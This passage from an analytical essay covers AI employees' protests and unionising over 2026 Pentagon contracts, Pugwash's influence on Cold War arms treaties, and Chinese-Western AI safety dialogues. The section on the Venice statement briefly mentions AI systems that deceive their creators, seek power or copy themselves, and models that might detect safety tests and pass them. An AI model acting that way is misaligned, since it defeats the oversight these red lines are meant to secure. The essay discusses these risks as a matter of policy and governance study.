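Employees had little success in the years between. In 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, according to TIME. Google kept its largest disputed contract, Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud computing and AI to Israel.

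Management had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the dispute. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that current and former staff now think they have much less influence than in 2018. Belfield had counted mailing lists and chat rooms among the things that helped AI workers organise, but the company owned them and could close them.

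### Military contracts in 2026

The next major test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

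More than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. OpenAI signed a deal anyway. At least one senior employee resigned, others objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

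This fits Belfield's point about companies that sell to the public, although it is hard to separate the staff's influence from the customers'. The concession was also fairly small, and OpenAI still supplied the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the parts of the contract that OpenAI had published gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he warned that other parts might weaken it.

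The most detailed account from Google is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by a research scientist who tried to prevent a similar deal. Turner describes a petition that asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose the deal. About 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Dean and 17 other people at DeepMind signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of this brief and partly because the company had given up Maven in 2018. Protest had therefore made Google look unreliable to a military customer, and may have delayed the deal.

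On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified military AI deal, as AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They wanted Google to stay out of classified work entirely because it could not monitor its models on the military's isolated networks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The letter did not stop the deal, and news that Google had signed it came out the same day. The letter eventually collected about a thousand signatures, and management told staff that it was proud to work with the armed forces.

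The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Google has no veto over how the military uses its models, and must adjust their safety filters when the government asks. Staff had asked for more, but they got only the unenforceable wording on surveillance and weapons. Google did withdraw from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and Turner accepts this as evidence that the company still refuses some work.

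Changes in the technology may partly explain why employees did worse than in 2018. Project Maven needed engineers to build something for the Pentagon, and they could refuse to build it. By 2026 the military wanted Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google already sold to other customers. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for students and programmers also improves it for the Pentagon, and can avoid doing so only by giving up work on Gemini, which is much harder than declining a single project. One DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

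### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

Some employees did leave. Turner resigned after Google signed, and in July he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. That was René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security and said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Two more DeepMind employees left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military AI was inadequate, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned over Google's work for the American and Israeli armed forces and told her story in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

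Four known resignations over six months put little pressure on a company of Google's size. Resignations can also weaken protest inside the company, as they did here, because Turner had organised petitions and Liguori had been helping to form a union.

The union is an attempt to correct the weakness Belfield identified in how bargaining is structured. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind's British offices backed a request for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The vote excluded staff outside the union, so it does not show how widely the idea is supported. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

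The talks did not settle the matter. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. The bargaining group would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Such a right would be harder to remove than a page of principles, because Google would have to renegotiate it. But winning the ballot might not give them this right. DeepMind says the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports the company, because an employer that the committee orders to recognise a union is required to negotiate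 only about pay, hours and holidays. Employees would then have to win the right to refuse military work through pressure, much as they tried to do without a union.

### Whether researchers are still scarce

Pay suggests that the most sought-after researchers have become even more valuable since Belfield wrote. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He may have exaggerated, since he was competing with Meta for the same people, but a company that makes offers anywhere near this size clearly thinks a few individuals matter a great deal.

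Other technology workers are in a weaker position. Meta sent lay-off notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, in 2026. That July, 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection against lay-offs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). People who fear for their jobs are less likely to threaten to quit. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that DeepMind has had no lay-offs for years and worries about losing staff. A small number of researchers who threaten to leave may therefore have more influence than in 2018, even if a petition with thousands of names may have less.

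Turner planned his campaign on this basis. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought ten of those people might be enough, or perhaps Dean alone. He also saw that a joint resignation by several senior people might fail, because Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay, and the rest would then lose confidence in the plan.

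Dean left Google in August to found a company with three other senior researchers. Pichai had tried over several meetings to persuade them to stay, which supports Turner's estimate of Dean's value. But no public evidence connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon contract. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign over it. That is plausible, but Dean might also have objected strongly and lost.

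Automation could reduce this leverage further. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, which weakens Belfield's claim that these companies cannot continue with a skeleton staff. If AI agents can maintain a service and run routine experiments for several weeks, a strike of that length would harm the company less. Companies may also need fewer engineers. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan thought shrinking staff numbers had already made it harder to organise the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven.

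The effect on the best researchers is less clear. Someone who chooses which experiments to run may become more valuable when AI agents can carry out many more of them, until AI systems can make those choices equally well. In the meantime, bargaining power would pass to a smaller group, whose members tend to be rich and close to management and often own company shares. They would have the most power to object, but they would also lose more money if the company did badly.

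Liguori thinks the staff who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT still have a lot of leverage, because these systems need people to work on them continuously and the companies "cannot afford strikes". No such strike has tested this. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that employees should unionise now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

### From one company to a law or treaty

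Even very scarce AI researchers bargain with their employer, which cannot make rules for its competitors. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government could turn to OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, all of which agreed to classified military use of their technology. Google's management could point to these contracts when its staff objected. Refusing would have lost Google business and perhaps exposed it to the treatment Anthropic received, and the Pentagon would still have had AI models from other companies.

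The contracts have also changed the veto analysis. In 2020 employees wanted to keep things as they were, so they only had to withhold their agreement. Now the companies supply the military, and employees who want to end this need management to give up a contract. If they want a legal limit, they also need the government's agreement, and either management or the government can refuse.

Organisers reply that staff at several companies could act together. This was the purpose of the joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees, and some DeepMind organisers hope workers elsewhere will form unions. Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed contract terms and that Elon Musk's xAI would have supplied its models regardless. But he thinks a refusal by Google, after Anthropic's, could have encouraged other companies to resist. Google could also have signed and then lobbied Congress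 for legal safeguards. Belfield cited a precedent for this kind of indirect influence, in which employees pushed many American companies to support gay and transgender rights publicly.

Liguori argues instead that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. On this view, employees' bargaining power helps lawmakers by protecting the people who can tell them what is happening inside the companies.

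The Google walkout offers some support for the organisers. After winning an end to forced arbitration inside the company, some of the employees lobbied Congress, which in 2022 gave people across the United States the right to take sexual harassment claims to court. They had many allies by then, including members of both parties and a national movement against harassment. Employees who want a treaty on military AI would need similar support at home, as well as the consent of rival governments that do not depend on their labour.

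## Did the Pugwash scientists change government policy?

Soviet leaders never depended on the labour of American physicists, so the physicists could influence them only by persuasion. The best-documented case in which they may have succeeded is missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier objected to the American argument for limiting missile defences, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting them. Scholars disagree about how much the scientists who met through Pugwash contributed to this change.

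### The terms of the ABM Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One of them, the ABM Treaty, prohibited both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a group of long-range missile launchers. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each, of either kind. The treaty had no expiry date, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, and it stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

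The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union roughly 1,600 launchers on land and the United States roughly 1,050, with separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Diplomats call the two agreements SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

### From American physicists to Soviet leaders

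The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book about how peace activists and scientists affected Soviet policy. He had worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party and the Foreign Ministry. In his account, American scientists developed the argument against missile defence and persuaded Soviet colleagues of it between about 1964 and 1967. Those colleagues then took it to Soviet leaders, who accepted limits on missile defence partly because of it. Rani Martin re-examined this account in a 2022 case study of Track II dialogue. The evidence is good for the early steps but weaker for those closer to the Soviet leadership.

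The argument against missile defence almost certainly came from American scientists. By 1964 they were telling Soviet colleagues that a determined enemy could defeat a missile defence, and that building one would speed up the arms race. Von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that they also proposed a treaty to limit such systems. The Americans had worked out the argument before they presented it to the Soviet scientists, so the meetings only helped to spread it.

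There is also fairly strong evidence that they persuaded some Soviet scientists. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista recalls that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the case for leaving both sides able to retaliate, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them. The idea must have seemed strange in Moscow, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. But during the 1960s, the American and Soviet delegates to Pugwash came to treat deterrence as the starting point for discussion, which displeased Japanese members who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

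The best individual example is Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led its Pugwash delegation. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence, but he was more sympathetic to it later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. But accounts of his views vary, and historians have few records of what Soviet scientists thought.

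A group of Soviet scientists later confirmed the general story. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, reports that they wrote to the Federation of American Scientists when the Reagan administration revived missile defence in the 1980s. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and would provoke an arms race, and they asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter writers wanted American help against Reagan's plan, so they had a reason to flatter. But they were also admitting that Soviet scientists had learned a central idea about national defence from the Americans, which they seem unlikely to have made up.

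It is harder to show that the scientists carried the argument to Soviet leaders. They did have privileged access to the leadership, which the lecture slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) attribute to respect for scientists. Several Pugwash participants knew Brezhnev, the premier Alexei Kosygin or members of the government's arms control commission, or worked under people who did. The leaders also took some interest in the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and their public disagreement attracted attention in Moscow.

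That December, American and Soviet specialists met for three days at the House of Scientists in Moscow, and Soviet officials attended. The confidential record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows that the Americans proposed an agenda and then agreed to use a Soviet one. One active Soviet participant, the engineer A. N. Shchukin, later joined the Soviet delegation to SALT. This is a very close connection between the private meetings and the official negotiations, but it does not show that the meetings affected what he did at SALT.

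Millionshchikov made much larger claims in a report to the Academy in September 1972. He listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The meetings mattered, he wrote, because their participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems". But Evangelista points out that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for the Soviet Pugwash group. This gave him a reason to exaggerate what the meetings had achieved, although his inside knowledge of the Soviet system makes it believable that participants informed officials in the way he described.

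Martin found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to Soviet leaders about missile defence. Soviet decision-making was so secret that this gap doesn't prove much, but it does mean that this part of Evangelista's account rests mainly on evidence of who knew whom.

The evidence that the argument changed the leaders' minds is weaker still. By June 1967 Millionshchikov had been sympathetic to it for nearly three years, but Kosygin clearly was not. At his summit with President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin said he was "still shocked" by a speech in which Robert McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial view of the problem, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.

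The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that Kosygin and his colleagues had never heard the relationship between offence and defence explained in detail before the summer of 1967, because the Soviet armed forces controlled nuclear doctrine. If so, the scientists had not yet explained it to them in detail, but still had several years to do so before the treaty. The military's control would also have made outside advice more valuable.

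Soviet officials later used the American argument in public and in private talks. They may have believed it, but they may also have chosen that language to show Washington they were ready to negotiate.

### Martin's test of six claims

Supporters of Track II dialogue make several claims about how it works, and a case can support one without supporting the others. Martin distinguished six of these claims and judged each against the missile defence case.

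| Claim about the dialogue | Evidence Martin found |
|---|---|
| Participants produce new policy ideas together | None |
| Participants change their minds about policy | Strong |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak |
| They pass the ideas on and so change government policy | Weak |
| Sharing information and building relationships makes each side trust the other to keep an agreement | None for sharing information, strong for building relationships |
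| They advance solutions that both governments can accept | Weak |

The strong findings all concern the scientists themselves. Martin thought they came to trust one another, but that their trust probably did not make officials in Moscow and Washington any more trusting. The governments also did not use Pugwash to tell each other about their missile defence plans. The scientists' trust did make those on the Soviet side more willing to believe that Americans who called missile defence dangerous for both sides were sincere.

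Martin was right to ask what would have happened without the meetings. A Soviet scientist could read the American case against missile defence in journals, and some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against the technology after reading and thinking about it. But these people were already unusually critical of Soviet policy. And the published articles discussed American interests, whereas an American at a Pugwash meeting could explain why missile defence would leave the Soviet Union worse off, listen to the objections and try again a few months later. Martin therefore thought the meetings probably made a difference to the scientists.

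Martin thought that whether the Soviet scientists changed their government's actions depended on what its leaders believed about missile defence. If all the leaders' technical advisers had concluded that it would not work, the leaders would have lost almost nothing by giving it up, and would have signed the treaty without being told that missile defence was dangerous. If some advisers were still optimistic, the leaders needed another reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument that it was dangerous may have been decisive. Martin considered these two possibilities about equally likely.

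Martin nevertheless called the case proof that Track II dialogue can have very large effects. That seems too strong. If there is an even chance that the leaders would have accepted the limits anyway, the case shows that such dialogue could plausibly have a large effect, not that it did. Martin also relied mostly on evidence from Evangelista's book, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on different archives.

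The size of the effect also depends on how much the treaty achieved. Martin doubted that it did much directly to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither government was about to build a full national defence. The treaty's larger benefit was probably political. It was part of the first arms control settlement between the two superpowers alone, and it made later negotiations easier.

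### Other explanations for the treaty

The most serious alternative explanation is that Soviet leaders doubted missile defence would work. Soviet engineers had run into trouble with their own projects, and some internal assessments were pessimistic. The leaders could have abandoned an expensive, failing system without accepting a theory of strategic stability. But the scientists had been arguing that missile defence was futile as well as dangerous. If Millionshchikov and his colleagues encouraged these doubts, they could have affected the decision even if nobody in the Kremlin worried about stability. The surviving evidence does not show how much of the pessimism came from them and how much from failed tests.

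Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement because they hoped it would improve relations with the United States, and the Soviet Union had reasons to save money. As early as 1960, Nikita Khrushchev had remarked that "missiles are not cucumbers", because nobody can eat them and a country needs only so many. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could negotiate without accepting permanent inferiority.

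A general wish for agreement does not explain why the two governments chose to limit missile defence, or why the Soviet Union waited. According to the State Department, Johnson pressed for a strategic arms agreement during his last two years in office, while Soviet leaders delayed it by linking it to Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia just before formal talks were to be announced.

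The Soviets also had a more self-interested reason to seek limits on missile defence. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Soviet negotiators pressing for limits on American systems because these were technologically advanced. A country that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to end it, whatever it thinks about stability. This may be the simplest explanation of the Soviet change, but it still requires Soviet leaders to have realised that American missile defences could threaten them, since in 1967 Kosygin had regarded defensive weapons as harmless.

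Kosygin could have learned the argument against missile defenses from American officials. McNamara explained it to him at Glassboro, Johnson urged him to continue the discussion with McNamara, and American negotiators made the same case during SALT. Martin accepted that these officials probably contributed to the Soviet leaders' support for limits, but thought that Soviet scientists trusted the Americans they knew from Pugwash more than Soviet leaders trusted American officials. Hearing the same argument from the Americans and from their own scientists may have gradually convinced the leaders. If McNamara's explanation persuaded them, some credit still belongs to the American experts who gave him his reasoning, but as advisers to Washington, as in Adler's account of the treaty, and not as members of Pugwash.

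Cameron explains the American signature by arguing that presidents used arms control to contain challenges to the two superpowers' dominance, as well as to promote strategic stability. Nixon wanted a missile defence programme mainly to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. The Senate approved the money by a single vote in August 1969, as opposition to the Vietnam War was turning into opposition to military spending in general. The vote made it clear that Nixon would struggle to pay for new weapons if the Soviet build-up continued. By late 1970 he had also made little progress on Vietnam or China and needed a success somewhere, so he sped up the arms talks. The two governments announced the outline of a deal in May 1971.

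Nixon defended the result in the language of arms control. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. In private, Nixon shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreements. His administration also kept developing a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and a new bomber, and fitted many existing missiles with several warheads each. He evidently had not come to believe that the United States should stop seeking an advantage.

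This weakens the claim that experts changed what the American president wanted, but they could still have had an effect. Critics in the Senate attacked missile defence as expensive and unworkable, and scientists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had supplied many of the technical objections. Because the Senate margin was one vote, the scientists' public campaign may have done more to push Nixon towards a treaty than any private advice.

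### Choosing a case because it succeeded

The ABM Treaty is one of the most favourable examples available for studying scientists' influence. Choosing cases by their outcome, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, can mislead researchers about what caused that outcome. A historian who studies only successful dialogues will find that the participants had friends in government and met often, but participants in unsuccessful dialogues may have had these advantages too.

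One reply is that a single case can show how a dialogue can succeed, even if it can't show how often dialogues do. If letters and interviews show that a Soviet physicist changed his mind after a particular conversation, that is still true even if other dialogues failed. Martin also suggested that a few great successes may account for most of the value of Track II dialogue, as they do for some other efforts to influence policy. If so, a potential funder would want to know how good the best result could be.

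The first part of this reply is sound for the persuasion of Soviet scientists, because the case shows how it happened. It is less helpful for the influence on Soviet leaders, because nobody has observed how that worked. The second part has a different problem. If the best case leaves an even chance that the dialogue ultimately changed nothing, a funder should be cautious about how large the great successes are.

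Neither of the SALT I agreements stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on each missile, although this also threatened strategic stability, because one missile could now destroy several of the enemy's. In 1985 Thomas Schelling complained that the negotiators had argued over numbers and neglected such technical changes. The theory of stability therefore had most success when it required governments to give up a system they doubted, and failed when it required the United States to give up a technology in which it led.

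### The 1963 test ban and public protest

The other treaty historians most often connect with Pugwash is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public opposition to testing is a competing explanation for this treaty. Millions of people feared radioactive fallout, and many of them joined or supported protests.

Summarising his research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) writes that protest had its greatest effect on American arms control by influencing which subjects governments discussed. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but had other proposals in mind, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that it had to prioritise a test ban. Protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they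 could become important again if a treaty needed support in the Senate.

Knopf's findings are consistent with the idea that scientists may have influenced the negotiations, when technical knowledge is most useful. But the best-known Pugwash contribution, the "black box" that American and Soviet scientists proposed in 1962, would have detected underground explosions. The governments avoided the need for it by leaving underground tests legal in the treaty. The proposal may still have helped to keep the two sides talking.

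Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, connects the treaty to Germany. The Soviet government feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and signing the test ban would make them much harder to develop. After the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would not acquire nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. McNamara assured the Senate that the ban could increase the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground. These considerations help explain why both governments accepted a partial ban in 1963, after years of protest and expert advice had failed to produce a treaty.

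Protest and expertise overlapped. People learned about fallout partly from scientists, and Bertrand Russell was also a leader of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. If Knopf is right, outspoken campaigners like Russell and Linus Pauling may have made it politically damaging for governments to ignore the subject, and so done as much for the test ban as the discreet scientists the Pugwash committee came to prefer.

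### Rubinson's review of the literature

The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the scholarship on Pugwash for a project funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Pugwash literature review* (2019), he found that Pugwash's influence was hard to measure because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated, and it had no central archive. Most of the work he reviewed dealt with the wider antinuclear movement or with relations between national Pugwash groups and their governments.

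Rubinson still found much testimony in the scientists' favour. According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, Rubinson cited people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the ABM Treaty who gave Pugwash direct credit for them. Rubinson thought Pugwash might have influenced Soviet policy most in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views against nuclear weapons, especially through two advisers, Georgii Arbatov and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov.

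Gorbachev's statement is better evidence than anything available for 1972, because it comes from the person who made the decisions. Nobody has produced a similar statement from Brezhnev or Kosygin. But Gorbachev was also being kind to an elderly campaigner, and he had many other reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons, including their cost. Velikhov (1989), describing his own achievement in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, went further and wrote that Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

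Karnofsky, who wrote for Open Philanthropy, thought the review made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics, but he noted that it surveyed other people's work and that he had not examined a detailed case for the impact. The low cost impressed him. In 1963 the American Pugwash group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, about half a million in 2019 dollars by his rough calculation, and it usually managed on half that. Even a small chance of having helped bring about a major treaty would be good value at that price.

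Other scholars are more reserved about Pugwash's influence. Kubbig (1998) concluded from previously neglected sources that Pugwash was historically important as a place to communicate, but that its influence had limits. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, call its impact on world politics "modest". The disagreement is partly about whether to judge Pugwash by whether it gave Soviet and American scientists a place to talk, or by whether governments would have signed different treaties without it. The first standard produces a more favourable verdict.

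Pugwash scientists very probably changed the minds of some influential Soviet colleagues, and may have tipped the decision on missile defence. They probably did not make the governments want an agreement, and it is doubtful that they affected the text of the test ban.

### Access, timing and repeated contact

The cases suggest three conditions under which such scientists are more likely to affect policy. The first is access to decision-makers. Millionshchikov held high office in an academy whose leaders the government respected, and Velikhov advised Gorbachev. Access mattered more than the freedom to speak. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after 1989 supporters of disarmament could promote their policies in Moscow more freely but had less success getting the government to adopt them. Under the old system, a scientist mainly had to convince a few men at the top.

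The scientists' influence also depended on timing. American scientists proposed limits on missile defence in 1964, and little happened for several years. The proposal became useful once the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, Nixon was short of votes for new weapons, and both governments wanted an agreement. The scientists could not create these conditions, but they had already spent years explaining the idea, so Soviet specialists understood it by then.

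The scientists also needed to meet repeatedly. Millionshchikov was not convinced the first time, and most of the persuasion took place outside the large annual conferences. A smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, held some of its meetings in the headquarters of the Soviet Academy. Garwin, who travelled to Moscow with the group, recalls it in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. But these people would hardly have known each other without the Pugwash conferences, because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security when the conferences began.

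Scholars chose the few cases behind these conditions largely because something went right, so the conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a new dialogue than as a recipe. Evangelista asked some of these questions about China in 2023, when he considered whether the Soviet experience could help with US-Chinese nuclear arms control. He did not know whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, or whether those leaders could act on scientific advice that the rest of the security establishment opposed. He also noted that Chinese and American citizens already have far more contact than Soviet and American citizens did, so a private meeting between scientists is less unusual now.

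## Do dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists reach those who decide?

Evangelista's question about Chinese scientists' access to their leaders is easier to examine now than when he asked it in 2023. Since October of that year, Chinese and Western AI researchers have held a series of meetings that their supporters compare with Pugwash. American and Chinese security specialists have discussed AI in a separate dialogue since 2019. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them in 2026. The unofficial meetings may have come first because they prepared the way for the official talks, or because governments were slower to start.

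### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The non-profit research organisation FAR.AI ran the meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has hosted the later meetings with partners in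 each city.

An IDAIS meeting lasts two to four days. Computer scientists and governance specialists discuss the risks of advanced AI, agree on a statement and publish it under their names in English and Chinese. The table is based on the organisers' own account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

| Meeting | Main recommendation | Whom the scientists met |
|---|---|---|
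| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated international action on safety research and regulation | No officials named, though the organisers hoped to inform talks between governments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
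| Venice, September 2024 | An international body to prepare for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and independent funds for research on safety and verification | Policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start | Senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies |

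Between 19 and 32 people signed each statement, so the groups were about as large as the first Pugwash conference. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four. This gives the series some of the repeated contact that helped American physicists persuade Soviet colleagues, although four meetings in less than two years is few by comparison.

IDAIS announced a fifth meeting for early 2026. That May, many of the same people took part in a separate scientific exchange in Singapore. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee of 14, nine of whom had attended IDAIS meetings or signed IDAIS statements. Another member worked for the Singaporean government's media and technology regulator. The same small circle of scientists meets in several forums, so its members may know one another better than the number of IDAIS meetings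 suggests.

### What the scientists asked for in Venice

The Venice statement is the most detailed. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, reproduced the statement's recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* and called the consensus historic. He also credited Pugwash with influence over the test ban and the ABM Treaty, though historians still dispute that influence.

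The scientists proposed that regulators first set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded one, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system's design makes harm unlikely. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trained the model further or released it. Auditors would have access to the company's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release.

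An international body would make sure countries adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Governments could enforce these by making access to their markets depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

This is much more specific than the open letters Belfield counted in 2020, and it would give negotiators something to put in a treaty. But some of the red lines would be hard to enforce. The ABM Treaty limited large radars and missile launchers at fixed sites, which satellites could photograph. An inspector checking whether a model could deceive its creators would have to rely on tests that the model might detect and pass. The scientists acknowledged in Venice that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model, and that experts still needed to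 agree more on where the red lines should be. They suggested several ways for one country to check another's claims, including independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips, but described these as future methods.

### The reception in Beijing and Shanghai

The organisers report that in March 2024 Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. This is the clearest sign in their accounts that anyone in power liked a recommendation. However, the organisers do not give the officials' names or posts, so their importance is hard to judge. Officials can also praise a statement to its distinguished signatories without intending to act on it. IDAIS does not claim that any government adopted a policy because of the meetings.

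The scientists met senior Chinese officials twice, but the organisers describe no comparable meeting with senior American officials. This is partly because two of the four meetings took place in China and none in the United States. Even so, a recommendation that needs both governments has been presented much more directly to one of them. Pugwash was similarly unbalanced in its early years, when its Soviet members had the better connections at home.

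### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a quieter dialogue since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The participants are mostly security specialists, whereas those in IDAIS mainly build or study AI systems.

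The difference in membership affects what each group sees as the problem. The scientists at IDAIS mainly worry that a developer could lose control of its own system, which could happen even if no other country were involved. Their remedy is to regulate developers. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, is more concerned about how governments would react to each other. She writes that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, one government may mistake another's technical failure for a deliberate attack. Her remedies include better communication about serious AI incidents and military confidence-building measures.

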